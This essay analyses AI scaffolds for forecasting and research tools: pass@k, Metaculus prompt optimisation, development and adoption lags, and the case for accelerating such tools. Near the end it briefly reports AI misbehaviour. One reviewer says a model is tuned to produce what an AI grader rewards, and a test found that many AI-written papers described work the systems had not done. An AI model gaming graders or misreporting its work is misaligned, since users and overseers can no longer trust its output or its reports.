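A higher score doesn't show whether a scaffold lets the model do something new. *Elicitation or Expansion* (2026) separates the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of its attempts:

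pass@64 = 1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%

A scaffold that raises the success rate to 50% makes the tool much more useful but hardly changes pass@64, because the model could already do the task. If a scaffold takes a model from never solving a task to solving it 5% of the time, pass@64 rises from 0 to 96%.

One of the paper's tests applied a scaffold for sorting texts into categories to datasets it had not been developed on. The scaffold slightly improved single-attempt accuracy on two of them, but with 64 attempts it did worse than the original scaffold on all of them, so it had apparently narrowed the range of cases the model could get right at all. People usually run a research tool only once, so greater reliability may matter more to them than this loss.

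Some of a measured gain can also come from using more computation. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) subtracts the parts of a gain due to overfitting and to extra computation, and treats the rest as an upper limit on real improvement. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more did better in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. A search that found this setting would appear very successful, although a developer could have selected it from the model's options.

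### The optimised forecasting prompt

Forecasting should suit automatic search better than most epistemic tasks because it has a ready supply of ground truth. In June 2025 Wilson, who runs much of Metaculus' research on bots, published the results of an automatic prompt optimiser. It started with 25 prompts, tried them on 112 open yes-or-no questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the next 25 by altering or combining the five best. Gemini also had access to the reasoning behind a prompt's worst forecasts. The search stopped after 100 prompts, and the best few were then tested on 230 other questions.

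None of the questions had resolved, so Wilson scored the forecasts against the community prediction, the combined forecast of Metaculus' users. The measure treats that forecast as the true probability:

Expected score = 100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

Here c is the community's probability and p is the bot's. Answering 50% scores 0, and copying the community gives the highest possible score. Scoring bots this way removes the wait for events and some of the noise, since one surprising outcome can't give a good forecast a bad score. As Wilson acknowledged, it also penalises a bot that forecasts more accurately than the community.

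Suppose the community forecasts 70% and the bot forecasts 90%. If the community's forecast is treated as the true probability, the bot's expected score is −10, while copying the community would score 12. But if the real chance is 90%, the bot's forecast would score 53 on average and the community's 36. An optimiser using the community-based score would then discard the better prompt.

The search seemed to work for two of the three models when measured against the community prediction. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, improved from −6.4 to 11.7 with the better of its new prompts. GPT-4.1 went from 15.0 to 21.5, though the margins of error overlapped. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse with both of its new prompts. The prompts written for GPT-4.1 also helped two other OpenAI models but lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that they suited OpenAI's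 models more than they improved forecasting in general.

The live test came in the autumn 2025 tournament, where events decided the scores. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points a question with the optimised prompt and 4.71 with the ordinary one, over about 350 questions, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*. Metaculus lists several possible causes, none of which it has tested:

- **Old forecasts.** Users don't all update when news breaks. A bot that had read that morning's news could lose points for disagreeing with a community prediction that was out of date.
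- **Opinions instead of facts.** The search rewarded prompts for reproducing what forecasters believed, including their shared mistakes.
- **Single forecasts.** Wilson ran each prompt once, but Metaculus' live bots normally combine five forecasts. A prompt that makes individual forecasts steadier has an advantage in a single run that mostly disappears after averaging.
- **Unrepresentative questions.** The search used only yes-or-no questions with more than 15 forecasters. The tournament also asked for numbers and had multiple-choice questions.

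Wilson kept the test questions separate, which is the standard protection against overfitting, but this didn't help because both sets of questions used the same flawed measure. A prompt can score better on new questions just by being better at imitating the community.

Chance could also explain the two-point difference. In spring 2026, each bot's average had a margin of error of roughly three to four points either way over a similar number of questions. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt also came seventh among Metaculus' 65 bots that season, ahead of some that used much newer models. The autumn result is good evidence that the large gain in testing did not appear in live forecasting, but weaker evidence that the optimised prompt is worse.

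The community prediction is a useful target while a bot is much worse than the community, which may be why the weakest model gained most. As the bot catches up, it is right in more of its disagreements with the community, and the measure penalises those too. Asking models to learn from their own results may not be enough either. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve on Forecasting* (Kacholia, 2025), nine models reviewed their forecasting performance and revised their prompts, but none improved.

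### How fast could a forecasting agent learn from real events?

Wilson's search required 11,200 forecasts. The better prize-winning bots in the autumn tournament spent about $1.40 per question, so running the same search on an elaborate bot would cost about $16,000, which a company or foundation could easily afford. But the search had four rounds, and each round after the first depended on the previous round's scores. If each round had to wait 50 days for its questions to resolve, the search would take 200 days, and developers would probably release a better model before it finished.

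Questions that resolve sooner shorten the wait for results. Metaculus runs a series of them called MiniBench, with automatically generated questions, and 54% of the bot makers it surveyed found the series useful for improving their bots. But a scaffold tuned on events a week away may still be poor at forecasting events a year away.

Bot makers already automate some of the work more modestly. The maker of nostreambot uses a coding agent each month to review the bot's biggest misses. Such a review can catch a unit error or a misread date after one bad forecast, without needing hundreds of outcomes. About two thirds of the autumn prize winners reviewed their bots' logs by hand, so an agent that did this well would save them time immediately.

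### Do the strongest models still need scaffolds?

Whether agents can build scaffolds matters mainly if better models still need them. The clearest recent evidence that they do comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% in a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

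Context management determines what information remains available to the model as a task goes on. In a long puzzle, a model that loses the record of its early moves may have to rediscover a rule it had already worked out. The 37-point difference can't come from a newer model, since the model and the benchmark were the same. Even one of the strongest models therefore performed far below its ability in a general-purpose harness.

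The comparison can't show which feature mattered, or whether the second harness also used more computing power. OpenAI may have trained Astra to work with these features. If so, some of the gain came from that training, and another company's model might benefit much less from them. OpenAI's engineers designed the features, so the result isn't evidence that an agent would have found them. A direct test would start an automatic search from the standard harness and measure how much of the 37 points it recovered on unseen puzzles.

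The result probably matters more for research agents than for forecasting bots. An agent that reads hundreds of pages has to keep track of what it has found, whereas a simple bot puts a few news summaries into one prompt.

### Where the bottleneck moves next

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that the quality of the models was the main obstacle to better epistemic tools two years earlier. The paper argues that many useful tools could now run on existing models, and that the larger problem is that few people have seriously tried to build them. As AI takes over more research and development, anyone with enough computing power will be able to have AI do that work. The remaining obstacles will then be computing power, getting people to adopt and trust the tools, and the lack of ground truth.

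Agents that build their own scaffolds would change who can build the best tools. A good system for tracking misinformation currently needs editorial judgement and subject knowledge, and Forethought thinks responsible builders tend to have more of both. Computing power is available to anyone who can pay, including people who want to mislead the public. Forethought also worries that early tools may keep the public's trust after better ones exist.

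Human judgement can replace some of the missing ground truth, but it takes up a larger share of the time as the rest of the work gets faster. If an agent writes 100 versions of a research tool overnight and an expert needs an hour to grade each one, the grading takes more than two working weeks. Forethought expects forecasting to avoid severe problems of this kind. That seems right in that forecasting questions eventually get answers, but Metaculus' experiment shows that a developer who can't wait for them can easily end up with a poor substitute.

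Software development offers an early test of the wider argument, because AI has already made coding much easier. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the top of that range, the amount of coding per release more than doubled. If writing code had been the main thing limiting releases, they should have risen almost as fast as coding.

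The finding is evidence against a simple version of Forethought's claim, that more coding effort is enough to produce the missing tools. But Forethought counts product design and deciding what to build as development effort, and an agent that did those well might increase releases more than coding assistants have. Some of the additional coding may also have made releases larger or better, which the count doesn't measure.

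The flat downloads fit Forethought's prediction that adoption will become the bottleneck, though they don't prove it. Users may take longer than developers to respond. People also have limited time for new software, so more programs may just divide the same users. Someone who asks an agent to write a private research tool never downloads anything, so download counts could miss one of the main ways self-scaffolding might spread. The study covers software in general, and epistemic tools could do better or worse than average.

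### Which lags get shorter?

Self-scaffolding should shorten the elicitation lag most, at least for tasks with quick and reliable scores. An agent can try a hundred scaffolds on a new model in the time a person takes to try a few. This would also make it easier to tell whether a model lacks a tool or an ability, because failure after hundreds of varied attempts is better evidence of a missing ability than failure after three. It would also weaken one reason to wait for the next model, since an agent could adapt the scaffold soon after each release. Tools that advise on decisions would gain much less, because the agent would have no good score for comparing scaffolds.

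The product lag should shrink less. Agents can write the interface, connect the databases and fix bugs, but someone still has to negotiate access to private data, decide what the tool is for and find out whether its answers are good enough to rely on. Automatic search does little to shorten the adoption lag. A lawyer must still check citations, and a minister with no duty to read forecasts can ignore them even if the scaffold that produced them is excellent.

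Suppose, as a made-up example, that agents cut the elicitation lag from six months to one and the product lag from six months to three.

| Lag | Research tool for one person | Forecasting tool for a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 6 months → 1 | 6 months → 1 |
| Product | 6 months → 3 | 6 months → 3 |
| Adoption | 2 months → 2 | 24 months → 24 |
| Total | 14 months → 6 | 36 months → 28 |

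The individual's wait falls by more than half, and the ministry's by less than a quarter. Halving the remaining development time again would save the ministry only two more months.

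## How long is the delay, and is it long enough to act on?

For most of the tools described so far, the longest delay comes after someone has shown that the tool works. Builders have usually taken no more than two years, and recently only months, to demonstrate what a model can do, but many of the intended users still don't rely on the resulting tools. A deliberate effort could make some tools available several months or more sooner, though in ordinary forecasting, companies have already achieved most of that speedup.

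### The lags side by side

The figures in brackets are the number of months since the previous stage. An open lag has not ended, so its length is measured up to December 2026. Users rely on a tool when they act on its output without redoing the work.

| Tool | First capable model | First demonstration | Product | Reliance by intended users | Confidence in the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | GPT-3.5, early 2022 | Instruction-trained versions, 2022 (a few at most) | ChatGPT, November 2022 (under 12) | Mass use by January 2023 (2) | High for the product, medium for the model |
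| Short answers with web sources | GPT-3, May 2020 | WebGPT, December 2021 (19) | Perplexity, December 2022 (12) | Open for professionals (48) | Medium, since GPT-3 needed training and was expensive |
| Long research reports | Unclear | Google's Deep Research, December 2024 | The same release (0) | Open for professionals (24) | High for the product, low for the model |
| Screening for systematic reviews | Llama 3.1, July 2024, or earlier | 2025 (6 to 17) | By 2026 (under 24) | Open | Low |
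| Forecasts better than a bare model's | GPT-4, March 2023, or earlier | Early 2024 (about 11) | By July 2026 (up to 29) | Hedge funds by September 2026 (about 2); open for most public bodies | Medium |
| Forecasts close to professionals' | Models of late 2025 or early 2026 | Spring 2026 (a few at most) | By July 2026 (a few at most) | The same as above | Low |
| Drafting group statements | Chinchilla, March 2022 | November 2022 (8) | None among the official cases (open, 49) | Open | High for the demonstration |
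| Sorting public comments | Unknown | Unknown | Consult, by 2025 | British officials, 2025 (under 12) | Low for the early stages |
| Advice on choosing between options | None shown to be good enough | None | 2026 | Open | Low |

The elicitation lag fell from 19 months for WebGPT to about a year for forecasting, and to a few months at most for the newest tools. The sample is small and uneven, and it leaves out tools that nobody has built yet, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. If ten tools became possible on the same day and five were built within a year, the average lag for those five would be less than a year, however long the others took.

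The product lag of up to 29 months for forecasting probably overstates how slow the builders were. The 2024 system was less accurate than the free crowd forecasts on Metaculus, so few people had a reason to pay for it. Once models could come close to professional forecasters, companies were selling a product almost immediately.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), published in February, describes tools that near-term AI could make possible. One is "ambient superforecasting", in which people type a question about the future, as they would into a search engine, and get an answer as good as a superforecaster's. Builders moved quickly here too, and something close to this was on sale within five months. In July, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten described getting a forecast from FutureSearch in five minutes for $8, with 212 sources. By December, according to Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting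 Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Metaculus had a tool called Autocast (unrelated to the 2022 question set) that people can use to forecast almost any question.

Forethought also sketched "scenario planning on tap", which would let people explore the likely results of different choices. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already offer conditional forecasts, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has shown that these forecasts are good enough to base decisions on.

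### How to calculate a window

A window exists if a deliberate project could make a tool available earlier than it would otherwise arrive. The project can't deliver before it finishes, or before a model is good enough, so the gain depends on the later of those two dates:

Time gained = default arrival − the later of (model suffices, project finishes)

If the result is negative, the gain is zero. Suppose a good scaffold gives a nine-month lead over ordinary models, as Metaculus estimated for forecasting, and takes two months to build. The table counts months from today.

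| Situation | Model suffices | Project finishes | Default arrival | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build the tool | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| The same, with a six-month lead | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A company will release one in three months | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| The model arrives in six months, and nobody else would build | 6 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| The tool needs 18 months of data, which others would start collecting in a year | 12 | 18 | 30 | 12 |

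Much of the gain depends on what other builders do. If there is an even chance that a company will release an equivalent tool in three months, the expected gain is four months, the average of seven if it doesn't and one if it does. Charity-funded projects also affect the gain. According to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, several projects from a 2025 fellowship are continuing, some with support from a funder called FLF. A new project that duplicates one of them gains little, even if no company is interested.

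The fourth row shows the value of preparing early. A team that waited for the model before starting would finish in month eight and gain seven months instead of nine. In the last row, collecting the data takes longer than waiting for the model. The project gains a year because it started collecting a year before anyone else. A better model can't shorten the wait if the data depends on real decisions and their outcomes.

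The two-month build time is an assumption, but it is within the range that makers of the top Metaculus bots reported. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If one person can build a leading bot in four weeks of full-time work, somebody else probably will, so a quick, cheap build also brings forward the date when the tool would arrive by default.

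First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gives a rough idea of what scaffolds add outside forecasting. In October 2026, a scaffold called ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra, the model inside it, solved seven on its own, according to First Proof (2026). In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved seven and the OpenAI model then inside it had solved five. GPT-6 Astra alone therefore matched ProofCouncil's score from the previous round, though on different problems.

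ProofCouncil also gave adequate citations in seven of its solutions, compared with four for Astra alone. It cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as the $36 for Astra alone. A scaffold can therefore make better research available sooner, but many users would have to wait for prices to fall before they could afford it.

### Can anyone predict the default arrival?

The default arrival date is a forecast, and its error can easily be larger than the gain. According to Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute's trend in October 2025 put parity between AI and superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems had probably reached parity on its benchmark, four months ahead of the central estimate. Metaculus's own forecast was too early. In February it projected that AI systems could pass its human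 community by April, but in May the models it tests with a standard prompt were still slightly behind.

If all models improve later than expected, the scaffolded tool and its ordinary replacement both arrive later, and the window between them may stay the same. The larger danger is that progress speeds up after a project begins, which would shorten the window. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is the 5% chance they gave in summer 2026 that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Some experts he spoke to see these underestimates as one large error spread over many related questions, which may not recur. Even so, a funder should plan for a shorter window than the trend implies.

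### The case for bringing tools forward

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, makes the best-known case for deliberately speeding up the development of AI tools. It concerns existential risks, such as human extinction, and covers tools for forecasting, negotiation, safety research and detecting new diseases. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible, and find it hard to imagine bringing an important one forward by decades. But they argue that markets have gaps and take time to work, since investors are still putting large sums into AI because they have not yet taken all the good opportunities.

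They expect a gain of only weeks or months for tools that are fashionable or obviously profitable, but tools that earn little, are hard to imagine or face some other obstacle might come many months or even years earlier. The table of lags is broadly consistent with this. Hedge funds wanted forecasts and soon got them, while the system for drafting group statements still has no place in a government process four years after its first demonstration. However, that delay comes mainly from a lack of mandates, so engineering alone would not have prevented it.

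Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons why a small shift in timing can matter. When AI improves quickly, a tool that keeps up with the newest models may be far more capable than one a few months behind. A small shift can also change the order of two events, so that a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. For example, a system that screens orders for dangerous genetic material is much more useful if it is running before AI can help people design new viruses.

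The second reason is easy to overstate. Suppose a protective tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from 30 months before the danger to 30 months after it. Getting the tool seven months earlier changes the order only if it would otherwise have arrived in the seven months after the danger, which has a 7 in 60 chance, or about 12%. A 12% chance of avoiding a catastrophe could justify a large grant, but in most cases the order would stay the same, and the tool would also have to be in use by the time the danger arrives.

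They suggest four ways to accelerate a tool:

1. **Data and tests.** Collect examples of good work or known mistakes, and create benchmarks that developers can aim for. A prize for better benchmarks may do more than collecting the data directly.
2. **Scaffolds and further training.** Improve an existing model for one task, even if the next model will make the work obsolete.
3. **Computing power.** Persuade AI companies and governments to devote some of their automated research to the tool.
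4. **Obstacles outside AI.** Build a better interface, establish a trusted name, or prepare an institution to adopt the tool.

One organisation can do most of this without anyone's permission, while slowing a dangerous technology usually requires others to agree. One recommendation is that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools now. That figure is a judgement about priorities that the measured lags can't confirm.

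### What could cancel the gain

In the appendices, Forethought discusses three ways such a project could fail. It may displace investment that companies would have made anyway. Later automation may make the same work so cheap that doing it early was hardly worthwhile. Or the technology may change so much that the work becomes useless, as happened to older translation software when deep learning replaced it.

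Forethought's reply to the first is that the market might take a year or two to adjust. If so, companies would react only after a nine-month lead had ended, and displacement would hardly reduce the gain. This is plausible for deliberation tools, which few investors follow, but less so for forecasting, where start-ups watch one another's results in public tournaments and can change their plans within weeks. A project can also attract investment by showing that a tool has users, and the resulting competition could keep that kind of tool ahead of its default path for longer than the original scaffold would.

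If AI will later be able to write software cheaply, that is a strong argument against writing it early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt themselves advise leaving some tasks until AI can do them cheaply. But automation does much less to speed up work that depends on people or on slow events, such as recording officials' decisions and the results of those decisions.

Because the underlying models may change, it makes sense to favor projects that finish soon or produce something many future systems can use, such as a good dataset. Even a short-lived scaffold can be worth building if it helps people create the data for its successor.

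### Would anyone use the tool sooner?

Getting a tool earlier doesn't help if decision makers ignore it. Alexander doubts that politicians will listen to AI forecasters any more than they listen to human experts. He himself rejected forecasts from two systems, which gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. His movement had recently put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty. He thought the question was unlike those the systems had forecast well. He may be right, but a minister could give the same reason for ignoring almost any unwelcome forecast.

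Whether an earlier tool leads to earlier use depends on what the institution is waiting for. If a ministry takes two years to get used to any new tool, one that arrives seven months early will also be used seven months early. But if the ministry won't act until a law takes effect in 30 months, a tool that arrives in month two will be used no sooner than one that arrives in month nine. In that case, a campaign to pass the law a year earlier could bring the tool into use a year earlier.

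Low prices are part of the answer, because they bring in users who could not afford human experts. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A small charity can therefore get a forecast on a question that would never have justified spending $10,000. These users can act without waiting for a committee, so the delay in building tools matters more for them than for a ministry.

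A public forecaster also needs time to build a track record, because nobody can judge it until its questions resolve. A tool that starts seven months earlier will always have seven more months of results. In Alexander's more hopeful scenario, people may gradually come to rely on AI systems that make some very good predictions over several years. An early version can therefore be useful even if few people act on its first forecasts, provided its makers publish them all.

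### Trust that a tool has not earned

Early adoption could also make people depend on the wrong tool. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and wide use builds more trust, so a mediocre early tool can keep its users after better ones appear. A company could strengthen the effect by having its tool praise itself and criticise rivals. Someone with a political aim could also build a seemingly neutral tool to manipulate people.

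People may give machines this trust too easily. Alexander expects people to accept an exact figure such as 11% from an AI, though they would call it falsely precise if a person gave it. But the choice of tool matters a great deal. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the ten best bots trailed the Pros by only 0.26 points a question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08. A buyer who has heard that AI now forecasts as well as professionals could easily choose a system that forecasts much worse.

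A tool can also get worse after people have learned to trust it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is highly intelligent but poor at working out what users want, and good at producing what an AI grader will reward. This is one reviewer's opinion, but the risk is real for advice tools whose makers upgrade the underlying model without repeating their tests.

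Research tools have similar problems. In a Carnegie Mellon test reported by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the systems had not done. The exact count is uncertain because GPT-6 Astra, which judged the papers, was also a contestant, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

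Forethought replies that some tool will be first whether or not responsible people build one, and that if they hold back for fear of lock-in, someone less careful may gain the advantage of being first. This argument is convincing when a company is about to release a tool anyway. It is weaker when nobody else would build one for years, because a hurried project could then create misplaced trust that would not otherwise exist. Builders should therefore know how soon someone else is likely to release a tool before they start.

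Independent testing reduces the danger in both situations. Forethought suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publicly evaluate other people's tools instead of building their own. This costs less and would give developers more reason to make their tools accurate.

### Does this work speed up AI in general?

People who think AI is advancing too fast may object to any project that makes it more useful. In the appendices, Forethought distinguishes tools by how close they are to AI research. A negotiation tool would affect the overall pace of AI progress only slightly. It might speed progress up by attracting investment and slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net effect to be very small compared with the benefit of a well-chosen tool.

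Tools that automate research are different, because better methods in one field may help in another. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having such a tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later. It does not estimate either, and people who disagree about the danger of fast progress will reach different answers.

The reply is convincing for deliberation tools and for forecasts on public policy, but less so for research agents, because a system that finds and combines scientific papers can help AI researchers too. A funder worried about this could pay for a citation checker or a set of test questions in medicine, which would help professionals without doing much to automate AI research. Improving a general research agent is riskier and gains less time, because the large AI companies are already doing it.

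Some users may also do harm with a better tool. Veniamin Veselovsky of Preseen said he was "a little bit scared" that Russia or China might have better forecasting systems, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A public project can't solve this, because rivals could use it too. But hedge funds and governments are already buying forecasts, so without a public version the advantage would go to those who can pay for private ones.

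### Where the windows are now

| Tool | Window in building | Window in adoption | Effect of faster model progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short-range forecasts | Weeks to a few months | Open at most public bodies | Closes the building window |
| Conditional, causal and long-range forecasts | Perhaps a year or more, mainly in data and tests | Little, until tests show that the forecasts work | Helps only if models also get better at these questions |
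| General research agents | Close to none | Open where professionals need known error rates | Lowers error rates, but audits go out of date sooner |
| Systematic reviews | Some months, for access to data and missing steps | Open until standard-setters accept the evidence | Improves extraction more than access |
| Group statements and public comments | Small | Probably years, where no office has to respond | Almost none |

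The lengths of the delays are judgements based on the earlier cases. They are most reliable for ordinary forecasting, where several companies sell forecasts and Metaculus offers its own tool. Alexander more recently estimated that general assistants trail the specialised systems by only six months. If so, a tool that took two months to build would have four months before general assistants caught up, even with no competitors. Since competitors already sell forecasts, another general forecasting bot would achieve almost nothing. Helping a health agency write useful questions and respond to the answers could achieve much more.

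Conditional and causal forecasts probably offer the best opportunity for technical work. Companies have released tools that make them, but buyers can't tell which tools give good advice. A public set of simulated decisions, together with records of real ones, would help every developer and stay useful after the current models are replaced. The gain could still be zero if models can't reason well about the effects of actions for several more years, because the data would go unused until they could.

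For research tools, the most useful technical work is an independent audit of how often each tool claims more than its sources support. Companies have some incentive to test their own tools, but customers have less reason to trust those results than an independent auditor's.

Deliberation tools need the least new software, so a funder would save more time by working with a city council than by funding software. The funder could help the council commit to voting on proposals with broad support and to protecting the consultation from manipulation.

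Faster model progress shortens the time for which building a tool gives an advantage. If models improved twice as fast, a scaffold's nine-month lead would shrink to four and a half months. After a two-month build, two and a half months of that lead would remain instead of seven. Because models would improve twice as much each month, the remaining lead would equal five months of progress at the old rate. If agents also halved the build time, three and a half months would remain, equal to seven at the old rate. The calculation gives no reason to expect a shorter budget cycle at a council, or to expect officials to need less time to judge a forecaster's record.
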